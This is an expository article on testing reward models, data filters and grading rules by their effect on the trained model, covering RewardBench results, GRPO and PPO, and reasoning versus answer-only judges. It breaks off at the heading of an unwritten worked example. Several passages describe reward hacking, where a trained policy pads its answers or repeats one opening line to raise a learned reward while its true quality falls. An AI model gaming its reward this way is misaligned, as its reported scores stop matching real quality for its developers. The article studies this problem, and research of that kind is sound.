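# Evaluating reward models, scoring rules and data filters by what they are used for

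## The stages of training and evaluation, and two ways to test them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers choose the text the model will learn from, train it on that text, adjust its behaviour with rewards, grade its answers, and use the grades to decide whether to release it. This whole sequence is a pipeline. A stage is any part of the pipeline that a developer could replace while keeping the rest, such as a data filter, a reward model or a grading rule.

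A developer can test a stage in two basic ways. The first is to test it on its own task, which for a reward model is picking the better of two answers. The second is to run the rest of the pipeline with the stage in place and measure the output. The first test usually takes far fewer resources, but the two can give conflicting results, and researchers disagree about how useful the first one is.

### From web text to a release decision

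Most training text comes from the web, and most of the web is unsuitable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete pipeline from the Allen Institute for AI, which began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules (blocklists, limits on length and repetition, a language detector) cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then gave each remaining document a quality score. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) explains that such a classifier learns to tell a small set of good documents from ordinary web text, and the developer keeps the top-scoring share. "Quality" therefore means likeness to the chosen examples, which for Olmo 3 came from chat and question-answering collections. The filter itself is scored on how well it separates the two sets on documents it has not seen,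 which does not measure whether a model learns more from the documents it keeps.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token of the filtered text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. Developers score this stage by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and by the loss on held-out text, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the actual next token. This stage produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the base stages took about 47 of the 56 days from the start of training to the final evaluation, on up to 1,024 graphics processors, so developers don't repeat them for every filter they want to try.

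In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good responses. This stage is also usually evaluated with benchmarks, which now cover areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions.

Then come preferences. Annotators, or other models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. From these pairs developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a single number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use it in its standard form. For a prompt $x$, answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a reward $r$, the probability that $y_1$ is the preferred answer is

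$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of $\log(1 + e^{r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})})$ over the labelled pairs. This average depends only on the difference between the two rewards in each pair, so adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. A reward of 7 therefore does not by itself mean that an answer is good.

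The usual score for a reward model is ranking accuracy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of test examples in which the best output gets a higher reward than every alternative. Most prompts in RewardBench 2 have four answers, one of them right, so guessing scores 25%. According to *OR Else* (2026), larger projects commonly select the reward model on held-out preference data, before any policy optimization.

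A developer can use the finished reward model without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes $N$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward:

$$y_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{y_i \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}} r(x, y_i).$$

Policy-gradient training goes further and changes the language model itself. Here the model is a policy $\pi_\theta$, a probability distribution over outputs with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The aim is typically to maximize

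$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the fine-tuned model the run started from. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the drift and $\beta$ sets its price. In each round the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. "Better" needs a baseline. In GRPO, a widely used method that Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set out, the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The older method PPO trains a separate model to estimate the baseline.

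The penalty is there because the reward model is a proxy trained on one collection of answers, and optimization pushes the policy towards new ones, including any that the model wrongly rates highly (reward hacking). A rising reward is therefore weak evidence of progress, so developers also evaluate this stage with benchmarks or human comparisons. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, puts its learned-reward stage last to shorten the time the policy is optimized against a reward it can game.

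Not every pipeline has all of these parts. Ettinger and colleagues trained their model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, and then used verifiers, which are rules that check a mathematical answer or run a program's tests. Shang and colleagues point out that verifiers make mistakes too, because answer-checking code misreads formats and unit tests are incomplete. Teams also repeat the sequence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes production training as a loop in which preference data, reward models and evaluation prompts keep changing. A stage's score can become outdated just because the stages around it have changed.

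After training, a grading rule turns the model's answers into scores by matching them to a key, running tests, or having another language model apply a rubric. The natural way to evaluate the rule is to measure how well it agrees with careful human markers. Noise also matters. Ettinger and colleagues dropped some yes-or-no benchmarks because models tended to swing between giving the more common answer and the rarer one. Finally, somebody compares the scores with a threshold, or with a rival model's scores, and decides whether to release the model, hold it back or keep training. That decision can't be scored when it is made, because judging it requires knowing what happened afterwards, and there is little to observe if the model is never released.

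### Stage-wise tests, end-to-end tests, and what lies between

Stage-wise evaluation tests a stage on its own task, without running later stages. End-to-end evaluation runs the pipeline with the stage in place and measures the final result. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a full run of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, the preference and optimization stages together) the gold standard for evaluating reward models, but prohibitively expensive.

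*EnGRICH* (2026) has a clean example of the end-to-end design. It compares four training runs that share their prompts, starting policy, settings and computing budget, and differ only in the reward model. Each run lasts 100 steps of GRPO, and the final graders are independent of the reward models used in training. Apart from chance variation between runs, any difference in the trained policies comes from the reward model. The experiment ends at a benchmark score rather than a release decision, so calling a test "end-to-end" always requires saying where it ends.

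Much of what developers actually do falls in between. The commonest compromise is the small trial run: train a small model on each candidate dataset, and pick the dataset whose model does best. The measure of success is decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that the small models put in the same order as the large ones. *DataDecide* (2025) reports about 80% for 25 datasets, going from models with 150 million parameters to models with 1 billion. Guessing would give 50%, so this is useful and well short of safe. (*Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that decision accuracy is Kendall's tau, a standard rank correlation, on another scale; without ties, 80% corresponds to a tau of 0.6.)

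A small trial run can give misleading results because of how it was set up, independently of its size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of one web dataset, the second more strictly deduplicated. Slightly increasing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, reversed the ranking of the two versions. They recommend using a tiny learning rate. With that change, the ranking of 23 datasets from the small model had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from a tuned 1-billion-parameter model.

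Other in-between tests carry a candidate through some of the later stages. Ettinger and colleagues tested each new data source for the last part of base training by mixing 5 billion tokens of it with 5 billion tokens of web text. They continued training on the mix and compared the result with a run on web text alone. They used the sources that did well in full 100-billion-token trials, then briefly fine-tuned the resulting models to check that the gains survived the next stage.

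On-policy tests also bring the stage-wise test closer to the conditions of use, because they use answers from the policy in training rather than the fixed answers from other models in an ordinary reward-model benchmark. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that when the two distributions of answers differ, the measured risk can differ too. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports an on-policy test that ran throughout training. Its two rewards were fitted to answers from four other models and then frozen, while the policy, a fifth model, kept changing. Because every question had a known answer, the experimenters could check the reward on all 25,600 samples in each run. The average value of the proposed reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign of reward hacking. This is good evidence about that reward with that policy, but the check depended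 on an answer key, which many tasks that call for a learned reward don't have.

### Three claims about what stage scores are worth

Write $s(a)$ for the stage score of a candidate $a$, and $F(a,c)$ for the final result when $a$ works alongside other stages $c$. Three positions are then easy to state:

- The strong isolation claim: if $s(a) > s(b)$, then $F(a,c) > F(b,c)$ for every $c$. Stage scores rank candidates correctly in every pipeline.
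- The weak isolation claim: the same holds for every $c$ in a class of pipelines named in advance.
- The strong context claim: only the final result $F(a,c)$ counts as evidence about $a$. The stage score counts for nothing.

Frick and colleagues come close to the strong context claim when they write that, in principle, "only the downstream LLM performance matters". But stage scores can still be evidence of that performance. Their paper builds a benchmark of cheap tests to predict it, which would be pointless if stage scores were no evidence at all.

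How useful the weak claim is depends on the class of pipelines it covers. If the class holds a single pipeline, checking the claim means running every candidate in it, which is end-to-end evaluation. A useful class is wide enough to save work but narrow enough for the claim to be true. Wang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for small training runs in random-feature models, a simplified kind of neural network. In these models, a small enough learning rate ranks datasets in the order of their best achievable loss as the network grows wider.

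The strong isolation claim assumes that the candidates have a stable ranking, meaning that their order by final result stays the same whatever the other stages are. Without a stable ranking, no stage score can do what the claim requires. An invented example shows why. Reward models A and B are each used to train two policies, P and Q, and each entry is the percentage of test questions that the trained policy gets right.

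| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 62 | 55 |
| Reward model B | 58 | 60 |

Suppose that P writes short answers and Q writes long ones, and that A judges short answers more accurately than B but overrates padding. A is then the better choice for P by 4 points, and B is the better choice for Q by 5. A benchmark with fixed answers gives A and B one score each, so it produces a single ranking, which is wrong for either P or Q. Adding more test questions won't fix this. If B had scored 54 with Q instead of 60, the ranking would have been stable, because A would have led with both P and Q, even though its lead would have shrunk from 4 points to 1.

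Rankings of datasets and reward models can reverse in practice. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that unfiltered web text went from the worst of their datasets to the best as computing power increased. Malik and colleagues found that reward models near the top of a benchmark can train worse policies than lower-ranked ones. Shang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this for rewards, which is that a reward's effect depends on the starting policy and the learning algorithm as well as on the reward's errors. These results refute the strong isolation claim as a universal rule, but they don't establish the strong context claim, since a score that fails in some pipelines may still be reliable in others.

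An end-to-end experiment with only one policy model cannot show whether its ranking of reward models is stable across policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models by the policies they produce, using one small policy model throughout, and concludes that the ranking directly reflects the reward models' ability. The experiment supports that conclusion only for this policy model. Pooling results from several policies can hide differences between them. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogues, combines best-of-N results from four policy models before computing its correlation. In the invented table, averaging gives A 58.5 and B 59, which looks like a near tie even though one policy does clearly better with A and the other with B.

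### Choosing a stage, trusting it, and finding a fault

How good a test has to be depends on what it is for. A test used to choose between components only has to rank them correctly. A reward model whose scores are all inflated can still be the right choice if the alternatives do worse in the given pipeline.

Deciding how far to trust a component takes more than ranking it against others, because the best of several poor reward models is still poor. It also requires knowing how large the component's errors are and where they occur. *Rufus-Air* kept instruction-following and agentic prompts out of its final stage because the reward model could not reliably judge complex constraints, a weakness that a leaderboard position would not have shown. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* compares average reward with true accuracy, which also helps in deciding how far to trust a reward because it shows whether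 the reward still corresponds to accuracy as the policy changes.

Finding a fault can take both an end-to-end test to reveal it and a test of a single stage to locate it. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots of their web archive at once, expecting better models. The models they trained on the result barely improved, which showed that something was wrong but not what. They then took one old snapshot and trained one model on the text that deduplication had kept and another on text it had removed. The model trained on the removed text was better. Reading samples confirmed that the kept text, a tenth of the snapshot, had more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Deduplicating each snapshot separately fixed the problem.

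## Does a reward model's accuracy predict the model it trains?

Malik and colleagues report that the RewardBench 2 benchmark takes about eight minutes to run on a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Several groups have compared scores on benchmarks like this one with how the same reward models perform in use, and found that ranking accuracy predicts best-of-N selection fairly well but training results much less well. Among reward models that are already decent, accuracy can fail to predict training results at all.

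Every experiment on this question needs a proxy for the final policy's true quality, such as human votes, answer keys, or another model whose judgments are treated as correct. The number of reward models also matters, because each one provides only one data point, no matter how many questions it is tested on.

### The first experiments, in 2024

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, appeared in 2024. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used it to test whether accuracy predicts the quality of the optimized policy. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Because nobody can query a true human reward function, they used each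 model in turn as the reference reward and the other nine as proxies. This gave 90 proxy-reference pairs from only ten optimized policies.

Let $J$ be a policy's average reference reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimized for the proxy, and $\pi^*$ the policy optimized in the same way for the reference reward itself. The outcome measure is

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)},$$

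the share of the possible gain that survives the use of a proxy. A value of 1 means that the proxy cost nothing, and a negative value means that optimization made the policy worse. The correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. The rank correlations (Kendall's tau) were 0.66 and 0.47, so accuracy put about 83% of pairs of reward models in the right order for selection and 73% for training, ignoring ties.

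Wen and colleagues call this a weak link, and found that reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Their setting also made prediction easier, because all the differences between reward models came from random label flips and the reference reward shared its architecture with the proxies. Reward models from different developers have different systematic biases, which would probably make prediction harder. The experiment therefore supports a probabilistic version of the weak isolation claim, for one policy and one family of reward models. Another early paper, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), used independent high-accuracy models as the reference and found that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones.

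Frick and colleagues used human votes as the ground truth for how good each trained model was. They had nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores each rate 16 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the top-rated answer became the preferred one, and an answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. They then trained one copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. They put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

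The best policy scored 1216, the untrained Llama model 1178 and the worst policy 1172. The 44-point gap between best and worst is small, corresponding to winning about 56% of votes. Four of the nine reward models produced policies no better than the untrained model. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. The policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 1204, while the one trained with a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 1173. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the worst policy.

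RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results. This may be partly because all nine models had scored well, so their scores varied too little to show a clear relationship, and partly because developers had been tuning their reward models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues later found that scores on the old and new RewardBench agreed less for other people's models than for models they had trained themselves, and took this as a sign of such tuning.

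Frick and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to predict training results. It combines 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena with 2,555 prompts that have checkable answers, each with 32 sampled responses. Accuracy on the human votes was the best single predictor of the trained models' final Arena scores, while measures of how well a reward model ranked whole language models barely predicted them. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the scores better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because the model being trained can exploit a weakness in any one area.

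The new benchmark's headline correlation is 0.77. With nine reward models, the usual 95% interval around that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and this doesn't account for the experimenters having compared 12 metrics across 12 domains. The benchmark's votes and the final votes also came from the same website. The result is decent evidence for the weak isolation claim in a narrow class of pipelines, with one policy, one round of DPO and one population of voters. Frick and colleagues limit the result to their base model and training algorithm.

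### RewardBench 2: the same reward models in selection and in training

RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in 2025, has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. Most of the prompts are real user queries that had not appeared in other benchmarks. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

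This is the largest selection experiment in this literature. A fine-tuned model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each prompt in seven standard test sets covering mathematics, coding, factual recall, reasoning and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answers it rated highest, and the experimenters scored those answers. Most of the tests have answer keys or automatic checks, so the scores are a fairly reliable measure of answer quality. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average score of the answers it selected was 0.87.

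This supports the weak isolation claim for best-of-16 selection, but the 0.87 applies only to policies whose answers vary in quality. The experimenters also tried generating answers with stronger models, but rejected those models because so many of the 16 answers were right that the choice of reward model made little difference. A developer whose policy already gets most questions right would therefore gain less from a better reward model and learn less from its benchmark score.

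For the training experiment, Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu policy each time, and averaged the results over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version that the same institute had trained with DPO scored 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
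| Same, but with very low benchmark scores | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Within the first group, benchmark scores differed by nearly 19 points, but this made almost no difference to the trained policy. The best policy of all came from a reward model that scored 55.5, second lowest of the nine. The correlation within the group, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.26, which for nine models is indistinguishable from zero. Across all 17 reward models the correlation is 0.72, but most of it comes from the worst one, which scored 6.1 and ruined the policy trained with it. Without that model the correlation falls to 0.21. A low score is a good reason to reject a reward model, but above about 50 the score is of very little use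 for choosing between them.

The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and the best selection results of the 17, but they barely improved the policy in training. Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, meaning the model from which each reward model started. The nine in the first row started from versions of Tulu, as did the policy, while these three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are both fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so a different fine-tuning history was enough to make a reward model less effective in training. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap.

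The paper recommends that practitioners "take the recipe" of a top reward model, meaning its data and training settings, and apply it to a model from their own pipeline instead of downloading the checkpoint. In a direct comparison using the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes, a Tulu-based reward model scored 68.0 on the benchmark and trained a policy that scored 60.4. Two Llama-based versions scored 72.6 and 72.1 on the benchmark, but their policies scored 54.5 and 55.8. Copying the recipe lowered the benchmark score by about 4 points and raised the final policy's score by about 5.

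The advice is sensible for PPO, but it rests on one policy and one lineage other than the policy's own. It doesn't fit the earlier human-vote experiment well. The third-best policy in that experiment was trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward, which belongs to a different model family from the Llama policy, while a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B produced no improvement. Frick and colleagues used DPO on answers sampled once from the policy before training, so lineage may matter mainly when the policy keeps changing. Nobody has tested each of several policies with reward models from several lineages under both PPO and DPO, which would settle the question.

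Switching benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. Malik and colleagues scored the same 17 reward models on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench, and both halves of Preference Proxy Evaluations. The four sets of scores correlated with each other at 0.89 or higher, and the Llama-based models came out at or near the top each time. On the original RewardBench, the Llama-based models scored 88.6 to 89.3, while the nine matched models scored 76.2 to 85.9.

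### Why selection and training give different answers

Best-of-N selection closely resembles the benchmark. In both, the reward model scores a handful of answers from another source, and the goal is to rank the best one first. Only the order of the rewards matters, and the set of answers doesn't change in response to the reward model's mistakes.

Best-of-16 selection also limits the damage from a reward model's errors, because it can make any given answer at most 16 times as likely. Suppose a policy produces a worthless answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model gives it a very high score. Best-of-16 returns that answer at most 16 times in 10,000. If the policy is instead trained on the reward model, each update makes the answer more likely, so the policy produces it more often in the next round and receives the high reward again. A KL penalty slows this process, but an error too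 rare to show up in a benchmark can still come to dominate the policy's behaviour.

Training a policy against a reward model usually leads to overoptimization. The learned reward keeps rising, while true quality rises for a while and then often falls (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). Two reward models with the same accuracy can differ in how soon and how steeply quality falls. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a large training project, RewardBench scores tracked the quality of reward models overall, but susceptibility to reward hacking had more influence on the trained policy's results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

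Wen and colleagues have more direct evidence that training and selection depend on different comparisons. They sorted answers by the reference reward and built test sets from different parts of the order. The tests that best predicted best-of-N results paired a middling answer with a poor one, while those that best predicted PPO results paired a very good answer with a middling one. This makes sense if training improves the policy until the remaining choices are all between good answers. Taking the test answers from the policy itself raised the rank correlation only slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, and lowered it for best-of-N, from 0.75 to 0.64. Those answers came from the policy before training, though, and the mistakes that matter most may concern answers it only learns to write later.

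Training uses the size of the rewards as well as their order, so *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) examines properties besides accuracy, including reward variance, and Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy. This measure usually predicts training results better than ordinary accuracy does, but sometimes still predicts them poorly.

*Personalized RewardBench*, which tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants, shows this difference in reach clearly. It used six reward models for both best-of-16 and PPO, with a very small policy of half a billion parameters. Another language model scored the outputs against each user's own criteria. Before training, the policy averaged 0.136. Best-of-16 raised the average with all six reward models, to between 0.179 and 0.226. PPO without a KL penalty produced averages from 0.077 to 0.333, and two of the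 six policies scored lower than before training.

Accuracy was a poor predictor of how well a reward model worked for either selection or training. The rank correlation was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training, and with six models it would have to reach about 0.89 to pass the conventional test of significance. The most accurate model came first in both uses, but the least accurate, which picked the right answer between 49% and 59% of the time depending on the topic, came second in both. The paper nevertheless concludes that its benchmark correlates strongly with policy quality. That conclusion relies on measures that mostly reward ranking the top models correctly, and on a comparison with older benchmarks that did even worse. This evidence gives little support to the weak isolation claim. The judge agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but each pair contrasts an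 answer written to meet the user's criteria with one written to avoid them, which makes the two easier to tell apart than the outputs of two trained policies usually are.

How researchers pick the final policy also affects the comparison. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which hides any later decline. A developer without an answer key can't tell when true quality has peaked, so may do worse with the same reward model.

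### Judges that reason before they answer

A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers and writes down which is better. It can give its verdict immediately or reason in writing first. Reasoning tends to improve accuracy on fixed tests, so a reward model that reasons first may seem the better choice for training other models.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested this on creative writing, using pairs of Reddit stories in which the story with more votes counts as the better one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge, called Gold, on 21,000 of these pairs to give immediate verdicts. Gold agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then had Gold label about 21,800 more pairs and used those labels to train smaller judges of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with an answer-only and a reasoning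 version of each. All the judges and policies were Qwen3 models.

On a fixed set of 1,000 story pairs, the reasoning judges agreed with Gold more often at every size. Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the update favoured the winner. Every ten steps, they saved a sample of the policy's stories. Gold compared these samples to produce Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

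| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy, in Elo points at peak (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) |

The answer-only judge trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, with an average lead of 126 points across all eight. Its policies also lost fewer points between their peak and the end of the run, an average of 60 compared with 130 for policies trained with the reasoning judges. One run with a reasoning judge shows overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating by Gold fell from 803 to 501.

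A short calculation shows how a more accurate judge can be a worse trainer. Let $\Delta$ measure how strongly the policy favours the story that Gold prefers over the other one, compared with the reference policy. With the right verdict, the DPO loss is $\ell_+ = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With the wrong verdict it is $\ell_- = -\log \sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The gradients differ by

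$$\nabla_\theta \ell_- - \nabla_\theta \ell_+ = \beta \, \nabla_\theta \Delta.$$

The effect of a wrong verdict depends on the pair of stories it concerns. A judge's mistakes largely cancel out if they push the policy in unrelated directions, but they add up if they all favour the same trick, and the policy then learns that trick. Accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, and it is measured on human stories instead of the ones the policy is now writing. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not measure it.

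These results contradict the weak isolation claim for this class of pipelines if Gold is a good enough stand-in for the truth, but there are good reasons to doubt that it is. Gold is also an answer-only judge from the Qwen3 family, so it may favor the same features as the other answer-only judges, including features that have little to do with good writing. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy began with the same line, and Gold still rated that policy higher.

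A follow-up with a different and much larger judge, also from the Qwen3 family, was inconclusive. This second judge compared the best policies in two settings and preferred the answer-only policy in 42 of 80 comparisons. Gold's ratings imply that the answer-only policy should win about 69% of comparisons in the setting with 4-billion-parameter judges and 82% in the setting with 14-billion-parameter judges. The second judge preferred it in 17 of 40 (43%) and 25 of 40 (63%), respectively. Forty comparisons per setting are few, and the second judge worked from different instructions, but both results are far enough below Gold's figures to suggest that part of the answer-only policy's advantage is specific to Gold's ratings.

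Raychev and colleagues also warn that their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. They trained the answer-only judges by supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges with GRPO, so the training method could have caused the difference. Each setting had a single training run, and the intervals in the table don't include variation between runs. The eight settings aren't independent either, because four of them use the same two judges.

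*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the opposite ranking. With judges of 1.7 billion parameters, policies trained with non-reasoning judges earned high rewards from those judges, but their scores from the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, then collapsed. Policies trained with reasoning judges peaked higher and then declined less. The reference judge is itself a reasoning model, so in both studies the winning judges worked the same way as the reference judge. This could be a coincidence, because the two experiments differ in many other ways. One check would be to have both kinds of reference judge, and some human readers, rate the same trained policies.

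One comparison by Raychev and colleagues avoids the difference in training methods. They saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its own training and used each version to train a policy. The judge's accuracy rose steadily from 59.7% to 82.3%, but the version at 79.2% produced a better policy than the final version did. This suggests that a developer can train a judge past the point where it is most useful, but the result needs repeating because it comes from a single ablation that still relies on Gold.

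*R-Align* (2026) scores the trained policies on general knowledge, science, coding and instruction-following tasks instead of relying on a learned reference judge. It compares two generative reward models with similar results on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and Preference Proxy Evaluations. Each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same conditions. The reward climbed steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on the tasks while the other's performance collapsed. Two reward models are too few to estimate a correlation, but they show that reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce very different policies.

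## Why a reward model's value depends on the model being trained

In policy-gradient training, a policy improves only through differences in reward between the outputs it produces. A reward model can rank every possible answer correctly and still give nearly equal rewards to the few answers that a particular policy is likely to write. That policy will improve very slowly, while a policy that tends to write different answers may improve quickly under the same reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves this formally. Shang and colleagues prove that some reward errors speed up training.

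### Reward variance and the speed of training

Reward variance measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the outputs of a given policy. For a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ and a reward $r$ with average $\bar r$ under that policy, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[(r(x,y) - \bar r)^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\left[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\right].$$

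The second form, which is easier to picture, is half the average squared gap between the rewards of two outputs sampled from the policy. Variance therefore depends on the size of the gaps, while ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards. Gaps between outputs that the policy almost never produces add very little to the variance.

The link to training speed is easiest to see in a tabular policy, which has one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each complete output and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function. The slope of the average reward with respect to each number is

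$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r).$$

The slope of the expected reward with respect to an output's logit is the output's current probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward. The sizes of these slopes add up to the average distance between a reward and the mean, which is at most the standard deviation. So when the variance of the reward is close to zero, every slope is close to zero, however accurately the reward model ranks outputs. The KL penalty doesn't help at the start of training, because its slope is zero when the policy and the reference policy are the same.

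A flat start doesn't by itself prove that training will be slow, since the slope could steepen after a few steps. The main technical work in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives shrink along with the slope. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the average of any chosen reward, including the true one, by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma \;\geq\; \frac{C}{\left(\text{average reward variance at the start}\right)^{1/3}},$$

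where the average runs over the training prompts. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. The number $C$ depends on $\gamma$, on the KL penalty, on the maximum output length and on how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. It shrinks with the square of the output length, so for answers of hundreds of tokens the bound is far too loose to forecast how long a run will take.

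Two more theorems compare reward models. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward takes arbitrarily long to rise, and a nearly always wrong one under which it rises fast. The slow one ranks all outputs correctly but gives them nearly the same reward. The fast one gives a high reward to a single good output and ranks almost all the others backwards, which does no harm because training only has to make that one output likely. The full version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, and at nearly every level some reward models train quickly and others slowly, so it is not a case against accurate reward models. For best-of-N selection, however, the paper proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

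The last theorem shows that the ranking of two reward models can reverse when the policy changes, which is a theoretical counterexample to the strong isolation claim. There are two good outputs, and each reward model gives a high reward to a different one and a low reward to everything else. A policy that already writes the first output fairly often, and almost never writes the second, improves quickly with the first reward model and arbitrarily slowly with the second. The result is reversed for a policy that writes the second output fairly often and almost never writes the first. Both policies start with the same average true reward, so the reversal isn't caused by one of them being better.

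All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a handful of samples. The two comparisons between reward models also assume a tabular policy, in which raising the probability of one answer doesn't make similar answers more likely. The lower bound on training time doesn't require a tabular policy and holds for ordinary language-model architectures.

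### A worked example

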